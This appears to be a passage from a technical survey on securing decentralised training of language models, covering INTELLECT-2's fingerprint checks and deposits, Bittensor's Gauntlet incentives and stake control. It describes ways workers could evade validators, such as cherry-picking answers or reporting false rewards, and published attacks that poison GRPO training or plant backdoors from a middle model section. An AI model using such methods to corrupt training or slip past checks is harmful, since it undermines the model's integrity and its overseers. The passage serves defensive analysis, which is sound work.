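In INTELLECT-2, strangers never send gradients. They generate answers, and a trusted group of machines computes the updates:

1. A worker downloads the current model, which is 62 gigabytes. This took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second.
2. A formula based on the worker's address and the step number selects the problems, so it cannot choose easy ones.
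3. The worker generates the answers, records a fingerprint of the computation and uploads both.
4. Validators check a random sample of the uploads. The training machines use the accepted files.
5. If a file fails, the validators reject it. The worker loses money it has put up as a deposit and has to leave the run.

Each training step used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. The answers came from a model at least two steps old, because sending out a new model takes a long time. In a preliminary test with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, delays of up to four steps did not slow learning. Answers from workers that fall much further behind are usually discarded.

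Staleness causes fewer problems here than in Kardam or BASGD. An old answer is still a valid attempt at the problem, and the trusted machines compute its gradient at the current model. The validator can also identify which version of the model a worker should have used and repeat the computation exactly with that version.

### Fingerprints of a computation

A hash, as in BTARD, would not work for this check because two honest machines can get slightly different results. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding errors. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fingerprint that tolerates these differences. Every 32 tokens, the worker records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. Rounding affects the largest values least.

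The validator feeds the finished text through the model and compares its own 128 values with the fingerprint. It can process all the tokens at once, whereas the worker had to generate them one by one, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generating. The main test counts how many of the 128 values differ in their binary exponent, a rough measure of size. The validator rejects the text if more than 38 differ.

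| Difference between worker and validator | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Other graphics processors or software | at most 28 |
| Hidden instructions added to the prompt | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

The fingerprint separated honest from dishonest computations without error in these tests, but the tests do not prove that it is secure. Ong and colleagues expect the fingerprint to be much less sensitive to small changes in a prompt or slight retraining of the model. A worker can also generate text with a model that needs less compute, then get a valid fingerprint by running that text through the correct model. INTELLECT-2 therefore checks whether the correct model would have been likely to generate the tokens in the text.

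The checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list leave two possible weaknesses. First, the formula determines which problems a worker gets, but nothing fixes the random choices made while generating an answer. A worker could generate 100 answers to a problem and submit the 16 that best serve its purpose, each with a valid fingerprint. Second, workers run the tests on generated code themselves, and the only listed check on the rewards they report is that the values lie within an allowed range. If validators do not recompute the rewards, a worker could report a wrong answer as correct.

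### Published attacks on generated answers

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, attacked training of this kind. The training used GRPO, the same reinforcement learning method as INTELLECT-2, which compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Machines shared the answers they generated, and hostile machines slipped in poisoned ones. On maths and coding tasks, some attacks reached success rates of up to 100% in as few as 50 training iterations.

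Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences, one that checks how probable the answer is under the model and one that uses a language model to judge it. These stopped every attack except one, in which the answers were correct but needlessly long. INTELLECT-2's checks resemble the probability test, so they would probably stop some of these attacks, but the study's results do not establish this.

Other researchers have studied systems that split a single model among strangers, with each worker holding some of its layers. Each worker passes its intermediate results to the next, and no other worker computes the same layers for the same text unless several hold copies of them. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) presents an attack by a worker that holds only a middle section of the model and never sees the text. The worker prepares a backdoor in advance on a substitute model,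 then adds it gradually during training. *SENTINEL* (2026) presents a method for checking the intermediate results. The method catches strong attacks more often than weak ones, which may go undetected for the same reason that small shifts do: they resemble the normal variation among honest workers' results.

### What payment can deter

INTELLECT-2 checks only some of the files, so it relies on deposits to discourage cheating on the rest. Suppose a worker saves $1 per file by using a cheaper model, validators check 5% of files, and a worker caught cheating loses $50. Cheating then costs the worker an average of $2.50 per file in penalties, which is more than the $1 it saves.

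The expected loss does not deter someone who wants to damage the model and is willing to bear that loss. If 5% of files are checked, an attacker who submits ten poisoned files has a 60% chance of getting all of them through. BTARD's guarantee holds regardless of attackers' motives, because it limits the harm they can do before they are banned. A banned attacker could return under a new name, though, so BTARD requires newcomers to compute correct gradients for many steps before their contributions count. This makes an attacker's influence roughly proportional to its computing power, but the rule is a heuristic.

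Gauntlet also uses payment to discourage workers from registering under many names. Each worker's reward is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score, so doubling the difference quadruples the reward. A person with ten processors should therefore earn more by combining them into one strong worker than by running ten weak ones. This deters only people who take part for the money.

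The payments come from Bittensor, a network with its own cryptocurrency. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), each project's newly issued coins go 41% to the workers, 41% to the validators and 18% to the project's owner. Validators must put up coins as a stake, and several of them jointly set the payments.

In the Gauntlet system of 2025, only the validator with the largest stake decides which workers' messages enter the model. It also tells newcomers where to download the current version. This validator fills the role of the trusted server in the other methods, so all the protection from scoring depends on its honesty. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) warns that someone could control the network by acquiring 51% of the stake, and proposes a cap on the stake that counts for any one participant. An attacker might need much less to control a Gauntlet run, since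 it would only have to hold more stake than the largest validator. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could spread these decisions over several validators.
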